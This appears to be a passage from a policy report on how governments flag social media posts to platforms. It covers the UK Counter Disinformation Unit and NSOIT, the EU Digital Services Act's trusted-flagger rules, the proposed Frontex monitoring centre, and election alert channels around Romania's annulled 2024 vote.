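British data protection law lets people request the information an organisation holds about them. Dozens of people in public life did so for Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023). A CDU report from May 2020 noted that tweets by influential users such as David Davis, a Conservative MP, were "highly critical of the government". Davis had questioned the modelling behind the first lockdown.

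Logically recorded a tweet in which a Big Brother Watch employee shared a petition against vaccine passports that more than 275,000 people had signed on Parliament's website. The company marked one of Carlo's tweets as a possible breach of Twitter's rules because the tweet supported the "narrative" that vaccine passports were a form of mandatory vaccination. It also logged posts by Alexandre de Figueiredo, a statistician who studies public confidence in vaccines and had questioned vaccinating all children. Its report on false narratives about the 2021 local elections included a news story about MPs, among them Caroline Lucas of the Green Party, complaining of Boris Johnson's "lies".

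Two other bodies kept similar records. One of them, the Rapid Response Unit in the Cabinet Office, described the broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer as a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report sent to 64 British officials and to US counter-terrorism officials. She had been vaccinated against COVID-19 and often discussed the benefits of vaccines on air. The government later apologised in writing.

The army's 77th Brigade, which conducts information operations, applied the label "malinformation", meaning potentially truthful information intended to cause harm, to a Guardian journalist's accurate thread about Britain staying out of an EU purchasing scheme. An anonymous soldier told Big Brother Watch that the brigade treated anyone whose profile did not state a real name and nationality as a possible foreign agent. That test is even weaker than the one the GEC applied to followers of Chinese diplomats.

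The UK government replied in its June 2023 *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU* that the CDU had never monitored individuals, did not monitor political debate, and referred nothing by journalists, politicians or political parties to platforms. The claim about referrals has held up so far. Carlo cites no document in which the CDU asked a platform to act against any of these public figures, and she accepts that she can't know whether it reported her own posts.

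The claim about political debate is wrong, because the files include arguments about vaccine passports made while Parliament was still debating them. The claim about individuals is true only in the sense that nobody was supposed to search for names. A search for "vaccine passports" still finds people who oppose them, and the report then records their opinions. The exemption covered only politicians, so the CDU could report a member of the public for repeating an MP's argument.

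The fact sheet also said that the Rapid Response Unit never had contact with social media companies. But Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) points out that in April 2020 a member of the unit emailed Facebook to ask for the urgent removal of a post in which a courier described his route delivering COVID-19 tests. The complaint was about privacy and security, not false information.

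### The emails to TikTok

After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, people falsely claimed online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, and rioters attacked asylum hotels across the country. NSOIT officials emailed TikTok on 3 and 4 August, the worst weekend of the riots. The emails became public in July 2025, after the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed TikTok. Cook's *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts* summarises The Telegraph's account of the emails.

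An official told TikTok about "significant volumes of anti-immigrant content" aimed at Muslim and Jewish communities, and about "concerning narratives about the police and a 'two-tier' system". "Two-tier" refers to the accusation that police treated white protesters more harshly than others. Officials also raised with "urgency" a post that called asylum seekers "undocumented fighting-age males" and included a photograph showing that the authorities had refused to tell someone where the asylum hotels were. An official warned that such posts created "significant risks" of violence at the hotels.

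The emails asked TikTok how it was dealing with such content but did not ask it to remove anything. Cook does not report TikTok's answer or whether it acted on the posts, and quotes no minister defending the emails. The government usually defends the unit by saying that only platforms decide what happens to a post. That is formally correct, and Cook quotes no threats. But NSOIT belongs to the department responsible for the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law under which a regulator can fine platforms, so a company has more reason to please NSOIT than it had to please CISA.

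The violence is the best argument for the emails. Rioters attacked hotels with people inside, and a false rumour about the killer had helped to start the disorder. Officials had good reason to alert a platform to calls for an attack, or to the rumour, which the police could correct.

The post about hotel locations is a harder case. The authorities had refused the request, so the photograph probably revealed no addresses, but officials may reasonably have feared that the post would add to the anger. Neither concern justifies reporting complaints about two-tier policing. Those complaints express an opinion about how the state behaves, which Elon Musk and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, were soon repeating in public. A government department should not tell a platform that criticism of the police is a problem.

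### The police team

The riots also led the police to expand their own monitoring. A parliamentary committee and the police inspectorate recommended a national system. In 2025 the Home Office announced the National Internet Intelligence Investigations team, based at the National Police Coordination Centre in London. The team looks for early signs of unrest and advises local forces, according to The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts*. Chris Philp, the Conservative shadow home secretary, accused the government of trying "to police what you post". Philp had been the junior minister responsible for the CDU from September 2021.

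The team has passed 106 posts to local police forces, 50 of them in June 2026, when there were protests in Southampton over the handling of a student's murder. The figures come from freedom of information requests and appear in *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026) by the Free Speech Union, which campaigns against such monitoring. The article refers readers to The Telegraph for more detail and does not report how many of the posts broke the law or what the local forces did in response.

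If the figures are right, they are tiny compared with the more than 200,000 reports that NCMEC sent to the German police in 2024, and an officer could have read every post carefully. But these are referrals, so they put the author at risk as well as the post. The coordination centre also describes the team's subject as "protest-related activity", and protest is usually lawful.

### Is this censorship creep?

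| Period | The unit's stated purpose | What officials or contractors recorded or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Protecting elections from manipulation | Subjects largely undisclosed |
| 2020–22 | Countering COVID-19 falsehoods that endangered the public | False cures and 5G rumours, but also criticism of lockdown modelling, vaccine passports and the prime minister |
| 2022–23 | Countering Russian falsehoods about Ukraine | Mostly state-backed disinformation, such as denials of atrocities |
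| 2024 | Tackling national security risks, such as threats from foreign states | Posts about asylum hotels and "two-tier" policing |

The unit's record partly fits Citron's definition of censorship creep, the spread of speech controls beyond their original purpose. The creep happened within the pandemic work, where the unit recorded criticism although it was set up to find falsehoods. Looking for "narratives" made this easier, since an analyst can record a narrative without showing that anything in it is false. The move from elections to the pandemic was not creep in itself, because officials had designed the unit for any period of high risk.

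The drift sometimes reversed. The government said that over 95% of referrals after Russia invaded Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation. Big Brother Watch said that by June 2024 the number of notices had fallen by 95% since its 2023 report. It credits its own campaign, though the fading of the pandemic must explain part of the fall. In August 2024, however, NSOIT wrote to TikTok about opinions on British policing. The evidence that the unit monitored lawful speech is much stronger than the evidence that it suppressed any. Carlo does not identify a lawful political post that a platform removed because the CDU had reported it, although the secrecy around the notices would make such a post hard to find.

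### Who checks the unit

Ministers oversee the unit and answer to Parliament for it. They received weekly updates from April 2020 to February 2022, and they belonged to the government that many of the recorded posts criticised. No regulator oversees the unit specifically. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which scrutinises Britain's spy agencies, complained in December 2022 that the government was refusing to let it oversee the unit. The department rejected 19 of Big Brother Watch's 20 freedom of information requests in full. It disclosed the unit's staffing and budget only after the Information Commissioner, who enforces data and transparency law, intervened.

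Gavin Millar, a barrister commissioned by Big Brother Watch, advised that many of the interferences with free expression during the pandemic were probably unlawful under Article 10, because suppressing lawful political dissent is not a legitimate aim. But Hallett (2026), the chair of the COVID-19 inquiry, found in *Module 4 Report* "in principle, nothing unlawful or inappropriate" in monitoring vaccine-related material online, according to Starkey (2026) in *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*. The inquiry stressed that the unit had policies requiring lawful monitoring and looked only at public posts. The Information Commissioner's Office also found no evidence that the unit had misused data. The inquiry asked Storey only about the period up to June 2022, so its finding does not settle whether the emails to TikTok were proper.

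No court has ruled on either question. Big Brother Watch took legal advice on NSOIT's policy and concluded that a challenge was unlikely to succeed without someone who could show that the team had affected them. Under the policy, staff should keep personal data out of their records wherever possible. This protects privacy, but it means someone whose post the team reported could ask for their file and find nothing in it.

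## The EU Digital Services Act: notices, orders and trusted flaggers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out who may flag a post to a platform, what the platform must then do and what it must tell the author. In Britain, by contrast, it took a campaign group, an inquiry and an American subpoena to reveal to the public how officials report posts to platforms. The DSA's flagging channels are all for illegal content, and much disinformation is lawful. In October 2026 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, suggested that the border agency Frontex should use several of these channels at once while also monitoring disinformation.

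### Notices, orders and reports to the police

The Act creates no speech offences of its own and treats a post as illegal content if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state. The same post can therefore be illegal in one EU country and legal in another.

Under Article 16, anyone can send a platform a notice about a specific post. The sender has to explain why the post is illegal, give its exact address and, in most cases, their name, and declare that they are acting in good faith. The platform must confirm receipt, decide carefully and objectively, and tell the sender what it decided and whether it used software to reach that decision.

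In the EU, a company that hosts other people's posts is not liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about. A notice is only a request, but it gives the company that knowledge if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the company then leaves the post up, it can lose its protection and be sued, whereas deleting a lawful post usually brings nothing worse than a complaint from its author. Companies therefore have an incentive to delete when in doubt. This incentive should be weakest for posts about disputed facts, since hardly anyone could tell that such a post was illegal without examining it in detail.

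Trusted flaggers use the same channel, but platforms must give priority to notices in their designated field and decide on them without undue delay. Platforms may still reject these notices. Under Article 22, the Digital Services Coordinator in each EU country, the national regulator for the Act, awards the status for a particular field, such as child protection or fraud. Applicants must show that they have expertise in finding illegal content, are independent of platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. If a flagger sends many imprecise or unfounded notices, the platform must tell the coordinator, who suspends the status during any investigation and can withdraw it.

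Article 22 requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but doesn't mention independence from governments. The Act's preamble names police internet referral units, including Europol's, as possible trusted flaggers for terrorist content. Danielle Citron warned in 2018 about notices from such units.

Orders come from a court or authority empowered to issue them by other EU or national law, because the Act itself gives nobody that power. Article 9 sets minimum standards for an order to act against a post. The authority must cite its legal basis, explain which provision the post breaks, identify the post exactly and describe how the platform and the author can contest the order. It must also limit the order's territorial reach to what is strictly necessary. The platform must tell the authority what it did and inform the author of the order.

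Article 10 covers orders to supply information about particular users. The company only has to hand over data it already collects to run its service. The authority must explain why it needs the data and why the demand is proportionate, unless explaining would harm a criminal investigation. The company must inform the user, but the authority can delay this.

The Act contains only one duty to go to the police unprompted. Under Article 18, a hosting company that comes across information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly alert the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them the relevant information it has. This would cover a message threatening to shoot people at a polling station, but not Mariya Avagyan's Instagram comment about coronavirus in Krasnodar. According to the preamble, Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling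 their users to look for crimes. The company doesn't have to tell users that it has reported them, which is understandable in an emergency but makes the narrow scope of the duty more important. German reporting portals send the police a wider range of posts, but not under this article.

| Route | Who starts it | What it covers | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 16) | Anyone | A specific post the sender considers illegal | Reasons, if the platform restricts the post |
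| Trusted-flagger notice (Article 22) | A designated body, in its own field | The same | The same |
| Order to act (Article 9) | A court or an authority with the power to order removal | A specific illegal post | That the order exists, the reasons for it and how to contest it |
| Order for information (Article 10) | A court or an authority with the power to demand data | Data on particular users | The same, sometimes later |
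| Report of a suspected crime (Article 18) | The platform | Threats to life or safety | Nothing, as far as the Act is concerned |

### What the author of a post can do

Article 17 requires a platform that removes, hides or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to give the author its reasons. The platform must name the law or platform rule it applied, set out the facts, and disclose whether software found the post or made the decision. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and under Article 20 the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

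Under Article 21 the author can also take the dispute to an independent body that a coordinator has certified. The body should normally decide within 90 days, and the platform pays the fees if the author wins. The decision does not bind the platform, and the author can still go to court at any stage.

Under Article 23, platforms must warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, then temporarily stop processing their notices if they continue. Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. "Manifestly" is a high bar in both cases, so someone who sends many arguable but mostly wrong notices would probably not be suspended.

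These rules provide much more due process than the channels in the United States and Britain did. Authors are told the legal basis and reasons for a restriction, and they have two levels of appeal outside the courts. But these protections begin only when the platform restricts something. The platform need not tell an author about a notice it rejects, and the Act gives no rights to someone whose post an agency merely records. The platform has to reveal who sent a notice only where strictly necessary, so an author could receive a full explanation for a deletion without learning that a public body had asked for it.

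### Where lawful disinformation fits

A false post that breaks no law falls outside Articles 9, 16 and 22, and also outside Article 18 unless it points to a crime that threatens somebody. People who know the Act well still blur this distinction. *There is literally zero funding* (2026), for which Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers, gives disinformation as an example of the illegal content that flaggers handle. But one interviewee, who works on the integrity of online information, described the Act's scope as much narrower than the group's daily work, which often concerns "highly problematic" posts that are not illegal.

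The European Commission's list of trusted flaggers adds to the confusion. In the spring of 2026, at least five bodies on the list, including two Greek fact-checking organisations, the Lithuanian group Debunk EU and a university institute in Lisbon, had "negative effects on civic discourse and elections" among their areas of expertise. The phrase describes a harm rather than an offence, but these flaggers may still send priority notices only about illegal posts, such as a false story that breaks a criminal law on false news like Greece's. A platform that receives a priority notice under that heading could easily mistake it for a complaint about falsehood in general.

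Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers lawful disinformation through risk assessments rather than flagging. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create. These include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as free expression, and negative effects on public debate, elections and public security. Under Article 35, the companies must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. They can change how they recommend posts, label deepfakes, alter their advertising systems or work more closely with trusted flaggers. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties.

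The duty therefore concerns the design of the service as a whole. A platform could meet it by making it harder for networks of fake accounts to push a story into people's feeds, without anyone deciding whether the story is true. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, and the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 have urged the Commission to keep to this approach and to look at recommendation systems as well as decisions about individual posts.

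Critics expect the opposite. *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026), an opinion column in Brussels Signal, objects that no statute defines "negative effects on civic discourse" and that the Commission both interprets the phrase and enforces it. The complaint about vagueness is fair, and vagueness is the first cause of censorship creep on Citron's list. The column goes too far in calling the Commission "prosecutor, judge and legislator in one office", because companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Still, a company that fears a fine of 6% might widen its own rules against false content and delete more before a court settles what the phrase means. The United States government has made similar accusations a matter of trade and visa policy.

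Platforms also receive flags about lawful disinformation through private arrangements, which the Act permits. A study the Commission published on 29 May 2026 found 47 voluntary trusted-flagger schemes (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four. Some covered harm to public debate or elections. Organisers often chose flaggers by reputation. YouTube's and Meta's schemes accept organisations with expertise in any policy area.

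These voluntary schemes usually test whether a post breaks the platform's terms, so the post need not be illegal. Article 22's conditions on accuracy, objectivity and annual reporting don't apply. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit had trusted flagger status under schemes of this kind. When a platform enforces its terms, authors in the EU still get reasons and can appeal. The reasons must cover what prompted the decision, but Article 17 expressly mentions only Article 16 notices and the platform's own investigations. The election rapid response system, through which fact-checkers and others alert platforms to urgent cases, is another voluntary channel. The voluntary channels therefore accept flags about lawful falsehoods, which the formal route excludes, but they have fewer safeguards.

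### Trusted flaggers at work

By 6 November 2026, national coordinators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*. A year earlier there had been 46. Most are child-protection hotlines, consumer groups, anti-discrimination organisations, copyright holders and firms that hunt pirated films and music. A few are public bodies, such as the financial supervisors of Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, which flag scams. None is yet a law enforcement body or an EU agency, although the Act's preamble lists police units and Europol as possible trusted flaggers.

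Trusted flaggers' notices make up about 0.1% of all those that very large platforms receive, according to a Commission figure quoted by the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026), so they can't be the main cause of deletions on these services. They may still matter in the flaggers' own fields, because they get priority and platforms have reason to take them seriously. The Commission praises the "quality and reliability" of these notices. The best check on that claim would be the share that platforms accept, by flagger and type of content.

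Sekwenz and colleagues emailed every trusted flagger on the public list in the autumn of 2025. Seven, about 15% of the total, agreed to interviews. The researchers did not interview platforms or regulators, so the results show only the flaggers' side. The interviewees consistently reported that the status came with no funding for the work. One organisation spent more than 200 hours on its application, which took six or seven months. That organisation leaves the flagging to whoever has time, and another described it as an extra task on top of its staff's other work.

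Platforms' reporting limits added to flaggers' work. Meta accepted no more than 20 links at a time, so one interviewee had to split a single report into dozens. Another platform accepted ten links per submission, through a page that expired after an hour. The interviewees also found that the public database of platforms' decisions left out much of their work. One organisation had sent tens of notices and found perhaps fewer than ten of them there. The interviewees suspected that platforms were recording the removals as breaches of their own terms instead of the law. If so, the database understates how often trusted flaggers prompt deletions, and platforms may be deleting posts worldwide that are illegal in only one country.

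Several flaggers use AI tools that scan platforms and list potentially illegal posts, which people then review. A flagger who protects intellectual property reported a very high success rate, but said this was because the subject is "a little more black and white" than political content. Copies of a film, like known illegal images, are clear targets for a scanner.

German consumer advocates have had mixed results too. heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports on the consumer federation vzbv, one of only four trusted flaggers in Germany. Facebook took seven days to act on a supposed animal sanctuary that was selling shoes for cows at 25 euros, which cost 3 euros on Temu. AliExpress removed nothing after any of three reports in 2025, one of which concerned a toy banned from sale in the EU. Instagram, Amazon and eBay generally reacted. The federation has filed a complaint about Google with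 the German coordinator. AliExpress's inaction is some evidence against the claim by the Act's opponents that trusted flaggers are a censorship force.

The attacks on German flaggers have nevertheless had consequences. REspect!, the first trusted flagger in Germany, has faced hatred and ridicule, and the US sanctioned two activists from HateAid, another German flagger. Groups that flag political speech can't avoid such attacks the way organisations that deal with counterfeit toys usually can. Combined with the lack of money, the attacks may leave the flagging of political speech to bodies that don't depend on donations or goodwill, which are often state bodies.

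### The draft guidelines

On 29 May 2026 the Commission also published draft guidelines on trusted flaggers for national coordinators and platforms. It consulted on them until 10 July and planned to adopt a final version before the end of the year. They were still a draft in mid-November. The final version will not be binding, but national coordinators will be able to consult it when deciding on applications for trusted flagger status.

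Paragraph 31 is the most important passage for government flagging. The Commission recommends there that authorities with the power to issue orders under Article 9 "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". An authority without such powers could apply for the status. So could a department of an authority that has them, if the department manages itself with enough independence and cannot issue orders.

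Jahangir describes two examples from the Commission. In the example of good practice, a market surveillance authority that can order removals applies for trusted flagger status, and the coordinator refuses because platforms could not tell whether it was writing as a flagger or as an authority. In the example of bad practice, an independent department of a public authority sends ordinary notices and a platform treats them as orders, although the department has no power to issue orders. The Commission's concern, which the Fifth Circuit also raised about the FBI, is that the sender's identity can turn a request into something like a command.

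Some critics think the exception for departments is too generous. eco (2026), a German association of internet companies, sees a risk of overreach and doubts that anyone could reliably separate a department's notices from its parent body's orders. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human-rights groups, points out in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* that the Commission offers no test for "sufficient management and operational autonomy". The coalition would allow only authorities that have no power to issue orders to be trusted flaggers.

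The coalition also raises a problem that paragraph 31 does not address, which is that a police unit with no power to order removals may be investigating the person whose post it flags. The unit could use a notice to get the post taken down without citing a formal legal basis to the author. Administrative authorities as well as courts can issue Article 9 orders, so the coalition overstates the contrast with notices when it says orders require judicial oversight. But an order must include reasons and a way to contest it, and an author who learns of an order also learns that the state was behind it.

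EFF and ARTICLE 19 also argue that police bodies should, as a rule, not be trusted flaggers. They say the police already have legal powers to seek removals, and that giving their notices priority as well would encourage platforms to treat every notice as an order. They also warn that a notice from a flagger in one member state is a poor guide to what is illegal in another, which is a problem because trusted flagger status is valid throughout the EU.

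The draft has stronger safeguards in other areas. The Commission reminds platforms that they need not act on a trusted flagger's notice, and that giving it priority must not replace an independent assessment. It wants the reasons given to authors to mention when a trusted flagger prompted the decision. Flaggers would report in detail on each notice, including the law they relied on, whether the platform disputed the notice and what the platform did. Outsiders could then estimate how often each flagger is right, as judged by the platforms.

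The Global Network Initiative also wants authors and the public to be told whether the flagger was a government body. It asks platforms to publish separate acceptance rates for government and private flaggers. It wants government flaggers to meet minimum standards and, because the draft sets no end date for the status, to reapply every two years. National coordinators can set an end date themselves. Ireland's regulator gave the status to three organisations for three years, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*.

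The draft treats automated detection mainly as a sign of competence, allowing applicants to cite technical capabilities and automated tools as evidence of expertise if people oversee them appropriately. Euroconsumers asks the Commission to state explicitly that AI detection tools count as evidence. But having such a tool proves little, because even a good detector produces mostly wrong flags when illegal posts are rare. Applicants who rely on software would give coordinators better evidence by having lawyers check a random sample of its flags and reporting the share that was correct.

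### The Frontex proposal

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation that would make the agency Frontex the central EU body for guarding external borders and organising deportations, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes a stronger Frontex* (2026). The plan includes an Online Monitoring and Response Centre that would read publicly available posts about the EU's borders and migration. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states must agree before the regulation becomes law.

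Jahangir describes three ways the centre could act on a post. It could send notices to platforms, and the agency would apply to become a trusted flagger so that these got priority. It could also ask national authorities to order a removal under Article 9 or to demand information about a user under Article 10. A request for user data is closer to a referral than to a notice, because it concerns the person who wrote the post. The agency could also work with authorities outside the EU on "the response to the online content identified". The Commission would have to draw up a crisis protocol, an emergency procedure agreed with platforms, for situations at the external borders.

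The listed subjects include unauthorised border crossings, people smuggling, cross-border crime and damage to border infrastructure, as well as disinformation, the use of migrants as a political weapon and other "hybrid" threats (hostile acts short of war).

Three imaginary posts show how much this covers. The first advertises seats on a smuggler's boat and is plainly illegal. The second is a false rumour that a crossing into Spain will open on Saturday. It may be dangerous, but it is lawful in most countries, so Frontex would have no grounds for sending a trusted-flagger notice about it. The third accuses border guards of pushing a boat back to sea. It is journalism or testimony if the accusation is true, but it counts as disinformation if the agency believes the accusation is false. The centre could collect all three posts but could properly ask a platform to remove only the first.

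The Commission has a reasonable case for part of the plan. It argues that smuggling networks increasingly organise crossings through social media. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, social media played a central part when thousands of people entered the Spanish exclave of Ceuta within a few hours in July 2026. Border officials would want to know about a rumour behind such a crossing, and could quickly publish a correction in the languages in which it was circulating. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat MEP who opposes the plan, accepts that platforms should take down smugglers' adverts but objects to a monitoring mandate that extends well beyond them.

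Twenty-eight rights organisations have asked the Commission to withdraw the Frontex powers. They mainly argue that the combined role "will logically and inevitably result" in platforms treating Frontex notices as substitutes for removal orders. A platform that rejects a notice would know that Frontex might next ask a national authority to order the same removal. The groups doubt that national authorities would feel free to refuse a request from an EU agency, or that people whose posts were removed could find out what had happened and challenge it. Gullo (2026), in EFF's *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, calls the plan "extraordinarily improper" and says Frontex has a record of failing to protect people from human-rights abuses.

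Asha Allen, who heads the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT Europe), told Jahangir that the proposal "goes against the Commission's own draft guidelines". It may not conflict with their literal wording, because paragraph 31 is about national authorities that can issue orders, whereas Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. But the Commission's stated reason for paragraph 31 was to keep platforms from confusing notices with orders, and Frontex would create that confusion. Allen is also right that the Act has no explicit safeguard against this kind of government flagging. The preamble's reference to Europol makes it harder to argue that lawmakers meant to exclude an agency like Frontex.

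The Commission answers that the plan respects the Act because trusted flaggers cannot issue orders and platforms would still decide. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said that Frontex would have to apply for the status like anyone else, but that she expected regulators to approve it because of its "special expertise". Under the Act, the coordinator in the applicant's home country decides, so Frontex, which has its headquarters in Warsaw, would presumably apply in Poland. Her prediction makes the requirement to apply less reassuring, because a coordinator can hardly ignore a forecast from the commissioner in charge of the Act.

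Her answer also covers only trusted-flagger status and doesn't explain why a centre that can act only on illegal content needs to monitor disinformation, much of which is lawful. Frontex could use its findings in migration reports without sending any notices. The Protect Not Surveil coalition, which campaigns for migrants' rights, argues in EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* that combined data from the centre would feed the agency's risk analysis and guide where it sends border guards. It also fears that Frontex could match posts with other data to identify individuals. This matching is a prediction, and the coalition overstates the trusted-flagger role when it says that the agency would gain "extrajudicial powers to police the internet".

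The coalition's historical argument is stronger. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU bodies handle personal data, banned similar monitoring by the EU's asylum agency. The same year Frontex itself withdrew a tender for social media monitoring after criticism about privacy. A new regulation would supply the legal basis these projects lacked, but that alone wouldn't make monitoring proportionate.

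Many of the people posting would also be outside the EU, since the coalition expects the centre to watch migration routes in the countries that migrants leave or pass through. The Act protects users in the EU, so someone posting from Morocco or Tunisia probably could not rely on its rules requiring platforms to give reasons and allow appeals. If Frontex shared a post with the government of such a country, the person who wrote it could face consequences that no European platform or court would review.

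Frontex would have far more money than most trusted flaggers. The Commission wants to give it almost €12 billion for 2028 to 2034, nearly double its present budget. The organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed were struggling to find staff hours for copying links into forms. If Frontex gets the status, it could soon send more priority notices on migration than any of them, and it has an interest in how people talk about Europe's borders.

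## Election alert channels in the EU and the Romanian vote of 2024 and 2025

The EU's rapid response system for flagging election disinformation is part of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which platforms, fact-checkers and campaign groups sign voluntarily. Public authorities may not flag anything through the system, so Frontex could not use it. The system was in place for Romania's presidential elections of 2024 and 2025, but Romanian election authorities also told platforms directly what to remove. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 election after the intelligence services reported a hidden campaign on TikTok.

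### How the rapid response system works

The system opens four weeks before a national or European election and closes one week after it, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections* page. Fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups that have signed the Code can use it to send signatory platforms reports of posts, accounts or trends that they think threaten the vote. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, can do the same. Flaggers should use each platform's ordinary reporting form first, so the system mainly gives them a quicker way to reach platform staff.

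A post can be flagged in the rapid response system as a danger to an election without any claim that it is illegal, which a notice under the Digital Services Act requires. The platform checks the post against its own rules and does not promise any particular action. The Commission says it provides only logistical support.

Critics have described the system differently. When the signatories activated it for the Hungarian election of April 2026, Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on 'disinformation' ahead of Hungary elections* (2026) reported that it allowed Brussels to require platforms to act swiftly, a power the rules do not give the Commission. But calling the system voluntary also needs some qualification. The Code became part of the Digital Services Act's framework on 1 July 2025, and CADE's *Platforms publish first disinformation reports under DSA-aligned code* notes that signing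 it now carries regulatory significance. In emails obtained by the House Judiciary Committee, Google staff wrote in 2023 that they had little real choice about joining such schemes. X did leave the Code that year, and Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, warned that it could run but not hide.

In July 2026 German authorities identified a Russian-linked campaign of fake news videos on X before a state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The system could not have passed on a flag about it, because X has left the Code and the system covers only national and European votes.

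Officials also have their own routes to the platforms. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, in 2024 Meta connected 23 national election authorities to a dedicated reporting channel and 13 Digital Services Coordinators to its channels for governments. Keeping officials out of the rapid response system protects its independence but doesn't stop them from flagging content.

### What happened to the flags

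The public could learn little about the system in its first two years. According to EDMO's *Weekly Pulse* (2026), platforms insisted on sharing as little as possible, which left room for "legitimate concerns, unfounded speculation, and outright lies". EDMO now tells its members to announce that they are taking part, publish the flags they send, and report afterwards how platforms responded. Members did so for the 2026 elections in Hungary, Malta and Cyprus.

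The platforms' reports under the Code mostly count their own enforcement. TikTok, for example, said it had proactively removed more than 5,500 pieces of election content in Romania, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *TikTok report on Romania's presidential election*. The best figures on flags come from the groups that sent them. Democracy Reporting International (DRI) reported suspected fake accounts in three countries that voted in the first half of 2025. For Hungary, *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from the research institute Political Capital and the fact-checkers Lakmusz. The civic group Funky Citizens' figures for Romania in 2024 appear in emails that the House Judiciary Committee obtained.

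| Election | Who flagged | What they flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, late 2024 | Funky Citizens | At least 334 TikTok videos | At least 153 removed worldwide; some others blocked by country |
| Germany, Romania and Poland, 2025 | DRI | 606 TikTok accounts | 414 removed |
| Hungary, 2026 | Political Capital | 1,739 items on Meta's services | 73% removed |
| Hungary, 2026 | Lakmusz | 86 links on Meta's services | 77% removed |
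| Hungary, 2026 | Political Capital | 15 adverts on Google | None removed, no written reply |
| Hungary, 2026 | Political Capital | 105 TikTok accounts | None removed; TikTok found no current violations |

Platforms clearly felt able to refuse removal requests. As with the Election Integrity Partnership, though, the removal rates don't measure precision. Google kept adverts that were substantially identical to ones Meta had removed. Meta has banned political advertising in the EU since October 2025, so flaggers had to show only that an advert was political, which is much easier than showing it was false. Even so, Meta removed just 61% of the adverts Political Capital reported.

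The Hungarian monitors found that Meta's quick responses did little to stop a determined advertiser. A Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures") ran 121 adverts for five AI-generated videos that praised a tiny opposition party and attacked the main one, TISZA, in a single constituency. The tiny party denied any connection, and the most likely purpose was to split the opposition vote. Meta usually answered reports within a day. But when an advert ended, the page nearly always relaunched the same video that day or the next, and it kept at least one advert running for 50 days. Meta seems to have treated every relaunch as a new case.

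Another video, about a soldier's widow, moved to a page created the day before, where it ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts in a constituency with about 76,000 voters. Voltsichina and colleagues conclude that the platforms responded to single items but could not detect patterns across several adverts, accounts or campaigns. Software is well suited to finding such patterns because matching copies of a video requires no judgement about whether its message is true.

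Some flaggers count removals and complain when there are none, which is hard to reconcile with EDMO's claim that the system's work "is about adding information, not removing it". EDMO's other claim, that the system is mainly useful for testing how platforms perform, is more convincing.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He was due to face the liberal Elena Lasconi in a runoff on 8 December. On 4 December the authorities released intelligence documents about his social media campaign. The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become much more active two weeks before the vote, including 797 that had long been dormant. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reported that each account used its own internet address to avoid looking like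 part of a botnet.

The next day the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data, as The Record's *EU demands TikTok 'freeze and preserve data' over alleged Russian interference* reported. On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round and cancelled the runoff. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok, covering the risk that fake accounts manipulated its recommendations and its handling of political adverts, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024).

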